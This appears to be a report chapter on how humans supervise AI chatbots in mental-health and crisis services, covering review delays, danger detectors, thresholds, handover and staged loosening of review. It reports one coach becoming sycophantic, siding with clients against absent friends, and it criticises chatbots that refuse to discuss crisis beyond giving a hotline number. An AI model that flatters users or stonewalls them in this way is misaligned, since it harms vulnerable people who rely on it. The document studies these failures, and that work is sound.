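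*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical chat run by the French health insurer Alan, where patients can start with the AI agent Mo or wait for a doctor. Mo replies without prior approval, but a general practitioner must review each message within 15 minutes. If the doctor hides a message, the patient can see that it was removed, and the doctor must take over. Once a doctor stops Mo, it can't rejoin the conversation. At the end, the doctor reads the whole exchange and checks in with the patient, so everyone who talks to Mo also hears from a human.

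During a three-week randomised experiment, Mo completed 298 conversations. Doctors rated 95% of them good or excellent and none dangerous overall. Patients in conversations with Mo were slightly more satisfied than those who dealt only with doctors (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5). The doctors who gave the ratings also worked on the service, and nearly all the researchers worked for Alan. Alan turned Mo off in psychological emergencies, so a crisis line can learn more from the results about the supervision than about the chatbot.

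If a doctor hides a message after 14 minutes, the patient may already have read it. This matters more for a remark about suicide than for a question about a rash, so a crisis service that copied Alan's rule would need a much shorter time limit.

### The Therabot trial

Researchers at Dartmouth College supervised Therabot, a generative chatbot that provides therapy rather than just gathering information. Its trial is the best-known evidence that such a chatbot can reduce symptoms. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* that 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either got immediate access to Therabot or went on a waiting list. The 106 people with immediate access received daily prompts to use it for four weeks and could continue without prompts for another four.

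Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that after four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.13 points on a 27-point scale among people given Therabot and by 2.63 among people on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the participants as diagnosed with these conditions, but Psychiatric News says they reported their own symptoms.

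Staff intervened 28 times, 15 of them after safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About 95% of the people with access used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each. If it replied once to each message, it sent roughly 26,000 replies, so staff corrected about one in 2,000. At that rate, a chatbot that sent all of the example helpline's 200,000 messages would need about 100 corrections a month. The true error rate may have been higher, because staff could correct only the errors they noticed.

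The 15 safety interventions are at least as important. There was roughly one for every seven people with access, although some people may have accounted for several. Nobody knows how those situations would have ended without the staff. The waiting-list comparison also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's therapy from the effect of getting daily attention or of knowing that help had begun.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, calls Therabot's supervision the most rigorous human-in-the-loop approach it found. Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring during chatbot use. Therabot's staff seem to have been on the loop, though, since they corrected replies that Therabot had already sent. Vedadi and colleagues write that conversations could reach a clinician within minutes.

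Such supervision is feasible in a trial of this size, since reading 26,000 replies at ten seconds each takes about 72 hours. Heinz told Digital Health Insights that no generative AI, including Therabot, was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health. Most commercial chatbots have nobody ready to step in.

### Grow Therapy's three layers

Grow Therapy's between-session coach had 352,649 conversations in about ten months, and nobody approved its replies in advance. Scult and colleagues describe three layers of safeguards meant to make up for this.

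Preventive design comes before launch. Psychologists write the coach's instructions, drawing on established therapies but requiring it to refer questions about diagnosis, medication or trauma back to the therapist. Developers then run simulated conversations in which the client's situation changes over many messages. A language model scores the coach's performance, and clinicians check a sample of those scores against their own. Testers also try to trick the coach into breaking its rules, and an outside security firm repeats these tests. If a new version passes, the company compares it with the old one in live use.

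While one model writes a reply to the client's message, another checks the message for signs of suicide risk, self-harm, psychosis, violence at home or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the coach checks in with the client and offers some suggestions. For example, if a client describes conflict with a partner, the coach may ask whether they feel safe at home. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays the 988 crisis line number and alerts the therapist.

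Continuous evaluation is used to look for problems that live monitoring missed. A language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then read some of the conversations, giving priority to those with safety alerts, low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of the rest, which is essential for finding problems the software didn't flag.

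Therapists can read their own clients' conversations and switch the coach off, but how useful this is depends on the information they get. The alert appears in the therapist's online portal. A therapist who is asleep or with another client may not see it for hours, and until then the person in danger has only a paused chat and a phone number. Scult and colleagues give no time limit for a therapist to respond to an alert, or for anyone to read a conversation that didn't trigger one.

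Grow staff wrote the account with two Stanford co-authors, one who advises the company and one who works with it on research. Scult and colleagues report that clients' language became more positive by the end of 62% of conversations, but they used a language model to judge this. There was also no control group, and people may well feel better after writing about their problems to anyone or anything.

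### What Grow's reviewers found

The clinicians who read conversations found two faults that the automatic checks had missed. The safety system was interrupting people who described panic-like symptoms and sending them to crisis services they didn't need. Grow adjusted the thresholds and says this reduced interruptions without making the system worse at detecting real danger, but it gives no figures.

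The coach was also agreeing with clients too readily about other people. Scult and colleagues illustrate this with an invented conversation about a friend who has bipolar disorder. The client complains that the friend is mean, the coach calls the relationship unhealthy, and a few messages later the coach recommends distance from the friend after hearing only the client's side. Each reply could seem supportive. Grow traced the problem to the amount of earlier conversation the model could see, which led it to adopt the client's view more and more. The company shortened that memory and reports that the coach became less sycophantic. With a shorter memory, though, the coach may miss something important that the client disclosed earlier.

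This fault makes the delay harder to define, because no single message is clearly the harmful one. The conversation would not trigger a danger detector, and a reviewer who approved replies one at a time might let each of them through. Someone has to read the whole conversation to catch the fault, and the client may have ended the friendship by then.

Grow's way of choosing which conversations to read could miss most of the poor ones. Clinicians found problems about four times as often in conversations the software rated as lower quality as in those it didn't flag, so flagged conversations are a good place to start. But unless the software flags more than a fifth of all conversations, most of the poor ones are among those it doesn't flag. If it flagged 5%, for instance, more than four in five poor conversations would be among the rest, of which clinicians read only a sample.

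### Delay as a design measure

Some trials have accepted very long delays before human review. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, researchers tested a version of Woebot that used generative AI and reviewed all of its generated text after the trial had ended. They found no failures of their predefined technical guardrails. If there had been any, the review would have come too late to protect the participants, though it would have protected future users.

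The table shows how long a message could go uncorrected if it didn't set off an alarm. The last column assumes the AI sends one message a minute.

| System | When a human sees the message | What the user could read first |
|---|---|---|
| Aselo's survey bot | Before launch | Nothing unchecked |
| AMIE in the Boston clinic | Within seconds | Usually nothing more |
| Therabot | During the trial, perhaps within minutes | Several more messages |
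| Mo | Within 15 minutes, if the doctor keeps to the rule | Up to 15 more messages |
| Welcome | When the counsellor joins, if they read back | About 12 messages in a 12-minute wait |
| Guardrailed AMIE | When the physician opens the case | The rest of the interview, but not the final advice |
| Grow Therapy's coach | When a therapist or reviewer reads the conversation, if anyone does | The rest of the conversation, and perhaps many more |
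| Generative Woebot | After the trial | Everything |

Alerts can bring a human in much sooner. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study, 8% of participants set off at least one alert. A clinician reviewed every alert promptly and decided that nobody needed a phone call. The study had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so a helpline would get many more alerts, and more urgent ones. In another pilot, *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, therapists could monitor the chatbot and receive alerts, but none went off. Perhaps nothing harmful happened, or the system failed to detect something that did.

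A service should therefore measure both delays, with and without an alert. The software can record when the AI sent each message and when a human first opened it. The average is a poor summary because the longest waits are the most dangerous. Suppose the example helpline's chatbot has a typical delay of two minutes, but 5% of conversations wait an hour before anyone looks at them. That would be 500 conversations a month, and about 15 of them would involve someone at imminent risk. Managers could also send a worrying message from a simulated user at three in the morning and time how long a human takes to reply.

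A limit on unread messages may work better than a limit in minutes. The software could pause the AI after three messages that no human has seen, tell the user that a person is catching up, and resume once someone has read them. Users would hardly notice the pauses on a quiet night but would wait longer when supervisors are busy. The wait is frustrating, but much safer than letting unread messages build up.

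### Whether people can review everything

Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every AI output is unworkable at the scale users need and may reduce safety, given the research on vigilance. Jacobson, one of Therabot's researchers, told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that the main drawback of human oversight is its cost. Vedadi and colleagues similarly argue that the growth of Mo and Therabot depends on how many clinicians are available.

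There is a strong argument against requiring a clinician to approve each reply, because a client who writes at midnight would have to wait and the coach would lose much of its purpose. Having someone read every conversation afterwards is harder to argue against. At five minutes each, Grow's 352,649 conversations would take about 29,400 hours to read, or 17 people working full time for ten months. That would be expensive but possible for a company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians.

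The work looks lighter still if the treating therapists share it. More than half of Grow's therapists have at least one client who uses the coach, and they would each average fewer than three conversations a month, or about 15 minutes of reading. Some would have many more, and Grow would have to pay them for the time. But a therapist reading three conversations by people she knows is much better placed to notice that the coach has heard only one side of a story than a reviewer reading hundreds by strangers.

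Clinicians who read only the conversations that software flags can catch more harm than reviewers who read everything, if the software flags enough of the harmful ones. Suppose it flags 70% of harmful conversations and clinicians recognise 90% of those. They catch 63% of the harmful conversations, more than tired reviewers who read everything and recognise only half. If the software flags only 40%, clinicians catch 36%, and the tired reviewers do better. Scult and colleagues don't report what share of harmful conversations their software flags, so their account doesn't show which approach would catch more.

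They also don't show that full review makes anyone less safe, though it could if a company relied on it and neglected the other safeguards, or if it took clinicians away from urgent alerts. A company that kept its alerts and added full review would probably catch more errors, though fewer than the extra hours might suggest.

The case for full review is strongest where an hour's delay could be fatal and there are few enough messages for staff to check them all. If the example helpline ran a waiting-room chatbot that sent five messages in each conversation, its staff would have 50,000 messages a month to check. At ten seconds each, this would take about 139 hours a month, a little less than one full-time job. Someone would have to be available day and night, but a crisis line already has supervisors on shift, and they could read the messages while the user is still waiting.

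## Detecting danger and handing over to a counsellor

Supervisors who read a waiting-room chatbot's messages as they arrive need to know which conversation to open first, and services that can't read everything need to know which conversations to open. Both need reliable escalation, which means passing a conversation to a human because of risk. Escalation can fail because the software doesn't detect the danger, or because nobody manages to reach the user afterwards.

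### Two thresholds for one detector

A danger detector usually gives each conversation a score, and the service chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Three figures describe how well this works:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk conversations that the detector flags.
- Specificity is the share of conversations without high risk that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are truly high-risk.

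In the example helpline, 300 of the 10,000 monthly conversations involve imminent risk. Suppose a low threshold gives the detector 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It finds 285 of the 300 and misses 15. It also flags 5% of the other 9,700, producing 485 false alarms. A supplier would advertise both 95% figures, but only 37% of the 770 alerts are true.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
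| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| High-risk conversations found | 285 | 255 |
| High-risk conversations missed | 15 | 45 |
| False alarms | 485 | 97 |
| Total alerts | 770 | 352 |
| Positive predictive value | 37% | 72% |
| Staff time at ten minutes an alert | 128 hours | 59 hours |

With the high threshold, staff get 418 fewer alerts a month but miss 30 more people. The low threshold takes about two hours and twenty minutes of staff time for each extra person found, which seems a small amount of time when that person may be about to attempt suicide.

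However, the high threshold may keep staff more attentive as well as saving them hours. Only one in 14 of the additional alerts at the lower threshold is true, and staff who keep opening harmless conversations may start to skim them. If the false alarms led staff to dismiss one in ten true alerts, they would act on about 256 of the 285, which is no better than with the high threshold.

Alerts also bunch together. Crisis Text Line gets its largest influx of texters at imminent risk between midnight and 4am. Suppose a third of the example helpline's alerts arrived in those four hours. At the low threshold, a lone supervisor would spend about 36% of that time on alerts, so roughly one alert in three would arrive while she was busy with another. At the high threshold, she would spend about 16% of the time on alerts, and roughly one in six would arrive while she was busy.

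False alarms can harm users too, as when Grow Therapy's coach sent people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services they didn't need. The right threshold for raising an alert depends largely on who else might notice the danger. A counsellor who is already talking to the user will ask about suicide whether or not the software raises an alert. A chatbot's user may have nobody else, so the threshold should generally be lower for a chatbot than for a tool that assists counsellors.

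A service can also use both thresholds. The 352 highest-scoring conversations could go straight to a supervisor, while the other 418 trigger a direct question about suicide and go to a supervisor only if the answer is worrying. If a person spent one minute checking each of those answers, the total staff time would be about 66 hours, plus the time for any new escalations. The helpline would find many of the extra 30 people with little more staff time than the high threshold requires, provided they answered the question honestly.

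### Catching words before the AI sees them

The Muslim Council of Britain (MCB) runs an AI helper that points people to Muslim-led mental health services. If someone types words that suggest immediate danger, such as "I want to die", the software intercepts the message before it reaches the AI and shows contact details for Samaritans, the text line Shout, the NHS and the emergency services. MCB's *How this helper keeps you safe* explains that the charity doesn't want to risk an AI answer at that moment.

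The great advantage of this design is that the AI can't give a harmful reply to a message it never receives. Staff can also read the word list, which stays the same when a supplier updates the model. Before each update, MCB tests the helper with 86 questions, including 20 crisis messages, and blocks the update if any of the 20 fails to bring up the crisis contacts.

Other services could easily copy that rule, but it proves less than it may seem to. Even if the 20 messages were a random sample of what people in crisis write, a perfect score would be compatible with missing up to 14% of such messages. A word list will also keep passing a test made of phrases already on it, so the testers need to add new phrases, ideally from people who didn't write the list.

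To find urgent texters, Crisis Text Line used a word list that started with 50 words, chosen largely by instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the list wrongly flagged messages like "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed ones like "I am walking towards the bridge". Adding "bridge" would catch the second message but also flag people describing their commute. Keyword scanning is nonetheless built into helpline platforms, according to the Social Science Research Council.

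### A second model that reads along

A second model can use context that a word list misses. Grow Therapy runs its second model during the conversation, while Sona, a wellness chatbot, has a language model read the full transcript after each conversation ends. Reading the transcript may reveal a pattern that no single message shows, but by then the user may have closed the app.

The second model can misread a message the same way the first does, particularly if both come from the same developer, so a service can combine it with a word list. If either one can trigger an alert, the list catches some of the plain statements that the model overlooks but also causes more false alarms. Requiring a message to match the list before the model reads it reduces false alarms, but the service then misses everyone whose words aren't on the list.

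### Changing the order of the queue

Crisis Text Line uses its detector to decide whom counsellors should answer first. Counsellors originally had to read all the waiting messages and choose by instinct. Its chief data scientist, Bob Filbin, calls that process slow in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *using data to help people in distress get help faster*. In 2017 the organisation described replacing its 50-word list with a model trained on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors later rated as high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model cut false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%.

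Crisis Text Line also reported that the model was 90.2% accurate. Accuracy is a bad measure for rare events, because a detector that never raised an alert would be 97% accurate at the example helpline.

A later version used neural networks and identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. At that rate, the example helpline would miss 42 people a month. Crisis Text Line doesn't give the matching false alarm rate, so it isn't clear how many texters the model wrongly moved up the queue. Each false alarm makes other people wait longer, which is partly why queue ordering belongs in tier 3.

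Crisis Text Line's median wait for high-risk texters fell from eight minutes to three, and it answered three-quarters of them within 11 minutes, down from 35, according to the organisation's figures, cited by a research team at Cerebral, a US telehealth company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that other texters also waited less, perhaps because counsellors could answer more people once they no longer had to read the whole queue.

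These figures are several years old, but the practice continues. Interconnected describes AI moving the most urgent messages to the top, and Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) has a section on triaging.

The model in *Detecting Crisis* read only a texter's opening messages, so if someone began with "hi" and mentioned an overdose ten minutes later, the counsellor still had to notice the danger. *Text Psychometrics*, which analyses Crisis Text Line conversations, suggests that a model could also alert the supervisor earlier in a conversation or give the counsellor a second opinion.

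### A crisis detector in daily use

Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, give one of the most detailed accounts of a working detector. It finds urgent messages at Cerebral, a company whose patients use the same chat system to reschedule appointments and to say that they feel suicidal. A filter first selects messages that contain at least one of 275 words and phrases. A fairly simple statistical model then estimates the probability that each selected message indicates a crisis. Every ten minutes, the system posts the likely crises to a channel where specialists review them.

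To set the threshold, the researchers asked six people, including clinicians and business leaders, how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the team settled on 20. If the probability of a crisis is *p*, ignoring the message has an expected loss of 20 × *p*, and raising an alert has an expected loss of 1 × (1 − *p*). The first loss is greater, and an alert is worthwhile, when *p* is above 1/21, or 4.8%. This assumes that the model's probabilities are right. On Cerebral's data, the threshold with the lowest total loss was 1%.

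A helpline can use the same method to choose between the two thresholds in the table. The low threshold finds 30 more people than the high one but produces 388 more false alarms, or about 13 for each additional person found. A helpline that would accept 20 should choose the low threshold, and one that would accept only ten should choose the high one. It is better to discuss this choice openly before launch than to accept the supplier's default.

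In October 2022, Cerebral's patients sent 102,471 messages, about 0.5% of which indicated a crisis. The company's crisis-detection system detected 97.5% of the known crises (its sensitivity), and 66% of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value). Daily sensitivity ranged from 89% to 100% and daily positive predictive value from 48% to 85%, so a week of good results isn't enough to judge a detector.

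The reported specificity of 97% covers only the messages that got past the word filter. Across all messages, daily specificity was between 99.4% and 99.9%. If it had been 97%, the system would have raised about 3,000 false alarms that month, not the 280 or so that the other figures imply.

The sensitivity figure is probably somewhat too high. Staff recorded missed crises only when they came across them in their ordinary work, and the researchers assumed that every other unflagged message was harmless, so a crisis that both the software and the staff overlooked counted as a correct result. The researchers also used a broad definition of crisis, which included domestic violence and ambiguous messages such as "I need help", so the results don't show how well the system could identify the people in most immediate danger.

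Specialists reviewed crisis messages within a daily median of eight to 13 minutes, whereas responses to chat messages had previously taken more than nine hours on average. There was no control group, but the improvement is too large for chance or a slightly quieter month to explain. Most of the remaining delay came from the software, which checked for new messages only every ten minutes. Specialists typically dealt with an alert within a minute of its appearance. A ten-minute wait is a great improvement for a clinic's inbox but much too long for a chatbot that replies every minute, so a chatbot's detector has to check each message as it arrives.

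At Cerebral, a human reviewed each flagged message before anyone intervened, and staff continued to look for crises among the unflagged ones.

### Telling imminent danger from distress

Before launch, Cerebral's detector had done far worse on a test set of 481 messages, with 99% sensitivity but only 12% specificity. Every message in the set contained a word from the filter, and some came from patients who had a crisis within the following week. Swaminathan and colleagues think the test messages were much harder to classify than everyday messages about appointments. A helpline's conversations are probably more like the test set, because most people who contact one are distressed.

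Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, studied 3,309 chats involving suicide risk from Sahar, an Israeli crisis service. In 312 of them, the volunteer and supervisor had judged the danger imminent and called in the police or child protection. A model that counted expressions linked to theories of suicide found 49.2% of these imminent cases, and 46.7% of its alerts were correct.

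The strongest sign of imminent risk was talk of a specific plan and intent to carry it out. Talk of depression, emotional pain and being a burden was more common in chats where the risk was less immediate. Levi-Belz and colleagues advise caution because the model performed poorly. But if the pattern holds, a detector that mainly measures how sad someone sounds could send counsellors to the wrong person first.

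On a voice line, a model can use tone and pauses as well as words. *Affective and Cognitive Distortions-Aided Suicide Risk Prediction for Long-Form Speech* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that correctly classified 78.7% of 1,494 calls to a Beijing hotline. Half of the calls came from people who went on to show suicidal behaviour within a year. With so many high-risk calls, the test gives little idea of how many false alarms a hotline would face. If the model were 78.7% accurate for both groups, using it to look for the example helpline's 3% would find 236 people and raise 2,066 false alarms. Predicting suicidal behaviour over a year is also a different task from deciding who needs a counsellor now.

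The best recent figures come from the language model that reads Sona's transcripts. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested it on conversations that four clinical experts had labelled. It flagged all 58 in which the person was actively suicidal and wrongly flagged two of the 309 others. At the same rates, it would find 300 people at the example helpline and raise about 63 false alarms, which is far better than either column of the table.

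Planning staffing around those numbers would be rash. With only 58 cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 94%. The comparison group also left out conversations with weaker signs of risk, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. Sona's developer ran the study, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how many disclosures the model missed in real use. A modern language model very likely handles context better than a word count does, but these teams used such different tests that we can't tell from their scores how much better.

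A helpline should therefore test a detector on its own past conversations, if it has permission to use them for this. Reviewers can start with conversations that counsellors escalated themselves and check whether the software would have flagged them. They also need to read some unflagged conversations to find danger that both the software and the counsellors missed. This is slower. At the low threshold, the example helpline has 15 missed cases among 9,230 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer choosing at random would have to read about 615 to find one.

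### When a referral feels like rejection

Many chatbots respond to danger by showing a hotline number and refusing to discuss the subject further. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that this protects developers from liability more than it protects users. A teenager who mentions their distress for the first time may find a standard referral invalidating and be less willing to ask for help again. Other users may have had a bad experience with a hotline or believe they can't use one.

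They would rather have chatbots behave like "community helpers", such as teachers and religious leaders who have learned to recognise a crisis and connect people to support. The chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep talking, and help the user find a next step they are willing to take. It might let them practise a call to a crisis line. It would also tell them that trained humans are more reliable, and would recommend emergency care when necessary, even if they objected.

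This is an argument, not a test of such a chatbot. Several of the authors work or have worked for Microsoft. The company sells general-purpose AI and might welcome their suggestion that developers who follow agreed guidelines should get some protection from liability. Still, there is evidence that just offering a phone number often doesn't work.

In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. When someone reported some intention to kill themselves, an automated tool offered crisis services, asked what might stop them from using one, and tried to correct any misunderstanding. The tool appeared 221 times to 36 people, who responded to it 87% of the time. None of them reported using a crisis service afterwards. The most common reasons for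 not using one were that they thought it wouldn't help, wanted to cope alone, or thought it would take too much time or effort.

The tool appeared whenever someone rated their intention above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, so many of these people may not have needed a crisis service at that moment. An earlier, much larger trial of a similar method found a 23% increase in the use of crisis services. The ResourceBot results show that a service can't count a displayed phone number, or even a tap on it, as a successful handover, but they don't prove that referrals are useless.

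For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a crisis and interviewed 16 mental health experts. The respondents' reasons for not contacting a human included having no access to a professional and not wanting to burden anyone. The experts considered human connection essential. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that AI should act as a bridge to other people, making the user readier to take a helpful step while reducing the danger of a harmful one.

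The accounts came from volunteers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a US charity, so they can't show how common these experiences are. Several of the researchers also wrote the paper arguing for community helpers, and neither paper tests whether an AI bridge brings more people to a counsellor. The idea is plausible, but a chatbot that stays in the conversation has more chances to say something harmful.

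A helpline with counsellors on shift can avoid much of this dilemma, because it can keep the safety of interception without ending the conversation. A counsellor can join the same chat, so the user doesn't need to find a phone, wait in another queue or start again. Until the counsellor arrives, the software can show messages clinicians wrote in advance, such as "I'm glad you told me. I'm getting a person to join us here."

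MCB's helper has no counsellor to bring in, and the charity doesn't know who the users are because there is no login. Showing phone numbers is a reasonable choice for a small signposting service. The helper could make the numbers feel less like a dismissal by adding a warm, fixed message and offering to explain what happens when someone calls.

### Alerted is not reached

Glasner and colleagues show how much can go wrong after a detector correctly identifies danger. They recruited adults online to try Sona and asked everyone a standard question about thoughts of self-harm or being better off dead. If someone reported such thoughts, the screen showed crisis contacts and a clinician tried to phone that person. In a second group, the language model's alerts also led to a call. In both groups, clinicians first tried to make contact after an average of about 11 minutes.

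They reached 25 of the 81 people with alerts in the first group, or 31%. In the second group, they also sent text messages and reached 73 of 172, or 42%. These people had joined a paid study and may have been less inclined to answer an unknown number than someone who had asked for help. Even so, the system would have seemed to be working well to a service that measured only how quickly its staff responded.

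Suppose the example helpline had to call people back and reached 42% of them. Its 285 true alerts would lead to 120 conversations. Reaching 60% would add 51 conversations, while switching from the high threshold to the low one would add only about 13. A service in this position would help more people by improving its follow-up than by buying a better detector.

Many of the people the clinicians couldn't reach were still using the chatbot. In the first group, 48 of the 56 had at least one more conversation with Sona after the alert. The app was probably a better way to reach them than the telephone, and Glasner and colleagues suggest studying follow-up through the chatbot. Bringing a counsellor into the conversation while it is still open would be better still, because the user is already there.

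### What the counsellor needs to know

Cerebral's alerts contain the patient's message, the time they sent it and a link to their medical record. A counsellor who takes over from a chatbot also needs to see what the AI wrote. The screen should first show the message that caused the alert, in the user's own words, then anything they have said about a plan, access to the means and when they might act. It should also show which questions the AI has asked and which crisis contacts the user has already seen.

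An AI summary can save time if the counsellor can open the original messages beside it. She should be able to greet the user without first reading a long transcript or asking them to describe the crisis again. A short opening such as "I've read what you wrote about tonight" shows the user that she has the information.

### Warning the user

Before the screening question, Sona told people that a member of the care team might contact them. Some were still surprised to be contacted, including people who remembered the notice. One had expected an automated message. Another was uncomfortable giving their emergency contacts' phone numbers to someone who had called unexpectedly.

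Glasner and colleagues interviewed only seven people, all of whom had heard from a clinician. Several found the contact reassuring, but they also suggested better warnings. One wanted a separate page at sign-up with the plain message "we might call you if we think it's necessary", and another wanted to know how long the wait would be. A helpline could give a short notice at the start and repeat it at handover, adding the counsellor's first name and an honest estimate of the wait.

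Users have a strong claim to know what could follow from a disclosure, even though a clear warning may also lead some people to hide suicidal thoughts, as Glasner and colleagues recognise. One participant texted a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan, and declined to make a safety plan. When the clinician couldn't reach the emergency contact, they asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and the police went to see the participant. That may well have been the right decision, but users should know beforehand that the police might come.

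### Giving the alert to one person

An alert that goes to a whole team may leave everyone thinking that someone else is handling it. To prevent this, the first of Sona's clinicians to respond posted an "eyes" emoji in the team's channel to claim the case, and the system kept sending reminders until they had recorded the outcome. If a call failed, clinicians emailed crisis resources and tried up to three more times over the next three days.

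A crisis line needs something faster. It could send each alert to a named supervisor on shift and pass it to a named deputy if the supervisor hasn't accepted it within one minute. Even after one of them accepts the alert, the case should stay open until someone has talked to the user or completed the agreed steps for a user who can't be reached.

Sona's clinicians reached 73 people in the second group, 44 of whom already had mental health support. A client's own therapist may know them far better than the on-call clinician does, and Glasner and colleagues suggest involving existing providers where this is safe. But the therapist may be asleep, so the alert shouldn't go only to them. The on-call clinician can deal with the immediate danger and inform the therapist afterwards, with the client's agreement where possible.

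### When nobody is free

In the second group, Sona's clinicians were on duty 24 hours a day from Monday to Friday. The service could schedule its questionnaires for those days, but it couldn't control when people talked to the chatbot. Eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend, compared with three of the 234 from questionnaires. If the example helpline had no weekend cover and alerts arrived evenly through the week, about 220 alerts a month would arrive when nobody was on duty, and 81 of them would be true.

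A service should decide beforehand what happens to users in danger when every counsellor is busy. The supervisor can leave a less urgent conversation, call in someone from a backup list, or transfer the user to a partner crisis line that has agreed to take them. Meanwhile, the software should tell the user the likely wait, keep their place at the front of the queue and show a number they can call immediately. It can also use fixed messages written by clinicians to ask whether someone could be with them, or if they could move away from anything they might use to hurt themselves.

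If the user stops replying, the supervisor needs a rule for how often to try again and when to contact emergency services. A service without backup at certain hours should switch the chatbot off then and direct people to a crisis line that is open.

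## Deciding when to loosen or tighten the human check

A service can tighten the human check for a few hours by switching a chatbot off when no counsellor is available. It also has to decide when to change the check for longer. It chooses a risk tier before launch, when it knows least about the tool, and that knowledge soon goes out of date as the supplier updates the software and staff get used to it.

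Nicholas Jacobson, whose team ran the Therabot trial, told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that the level of human oversight should depend on the evidence that the AI is safe and effective. He thinks regulators should set the requirement according to what a tool is for, how risky it is and how safely it works on its own.

### Evidence gathered while people watch

Jacobson's principle is difficult to apply because most of the evidence comes from periods when people were supervising the AI. Therabot, for example, achieved its good results with human supervision, so a service that removed the supervisors would be using an untested system.

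A helpline can partly solve this problem by using logs of the AI's original output to estimate the AI's own error rate. But the logs can't show what would have happened to users if nobody had caught the errors.

A reviewer's approval is also weaker evidence than it looks, even without automation bias, because she can judge only the information the AI collected. If a chatbot never asks whether someone has been saving up tablets, the transcript may look safe.

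A service has good reason to reduce supervision of a tool gradually, because the only way to find out how the tool performs with less supervision is to try it.

### Four steps

| Step | What people check | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Run the AI silently | Staff compare its output with their own, and users never see it | Serious errors are no more common than in counsellors' own work, including in high-risk conversations |
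| Review every output | A person reads everything, before it takes effect if possible | Enough cases to put a tolerable limit on the AI's own rate of serious error, and a tested route to a human |
| Review a sample | A random share, plus every complaint and incident | Good evidence that alerts find nearly all the serious errors |
| Rely on alerts | Flagged cases, plus a small random sample | There is no further step, and the random sample continues |

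Silent running suits a triage tool or a note-taker well. It's less informative for a chatbot because the user is answering the counsellor, not the AI. Staff can judge whether the chatbot's next message would have been good, but they can't see how the conversation would have continued. The helpline needs simulated users to test that.

The biggest step in loosening the check is moving from reviewing everything to reviewing a sample, because most errors then reach users uncorrected. Suppose the example helpline's chatbot makes ten serious errors a month, each in a different conversation. A random 5% sample of conversations would miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would miss them all in about 35%. Sampling can estimate the error rate over time, but it protects very few of the people who talk to the chatbot in the meantime.

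The last move requires evidence that a crisis line may never be able to collect. Reviewing a 5% sample would turn up one of those serious errors every two months on average, so it would take about five years to find 30 and see how many had triggered an alert. Simulated conversations can provide some of that evidence, but they can't include dangers nobody has thought of.

Many tools should therefore stop partway through these steps. A program that writes monthly reports can move to spot checks quite soon. A copilot should stay at the second step for as long as the service uses it, because it becomes a chatbot if its drafts are sent without anyone reading them first.

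### The rule of three

If reviewers check *n* independent cases and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one case is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

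After reviewers check 250 cases and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 conversations a month at the example helpline. After 3,000 such cases, it could be as high as 0.1%, or ten a month. The helpline has 3,000 conversations every nine days, but reading them at five minutes each would take 250 hours. If reviewers found one serious error among the 3,000, the upper limit would rise to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases reviewed, or 16 conversations a month.

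The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only 60%, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (0.6 × *n*), which is 2% after 250 cases in which they found no serious error.

It also assumes that the reviewed cases resemble future ones. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so 250 error-free conversations about exam stress would have revealed nothing about Tessa's advice on weight. Among 250 random conversations at the example helpline, only seven or eight would involve imminent risk. Even if the chatbot handled all of those well, it might still fail about a third of people at imminent risk. A helpline should therefore count its high-risk conversations separately and review more of them.

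### Utah's prescription pilots

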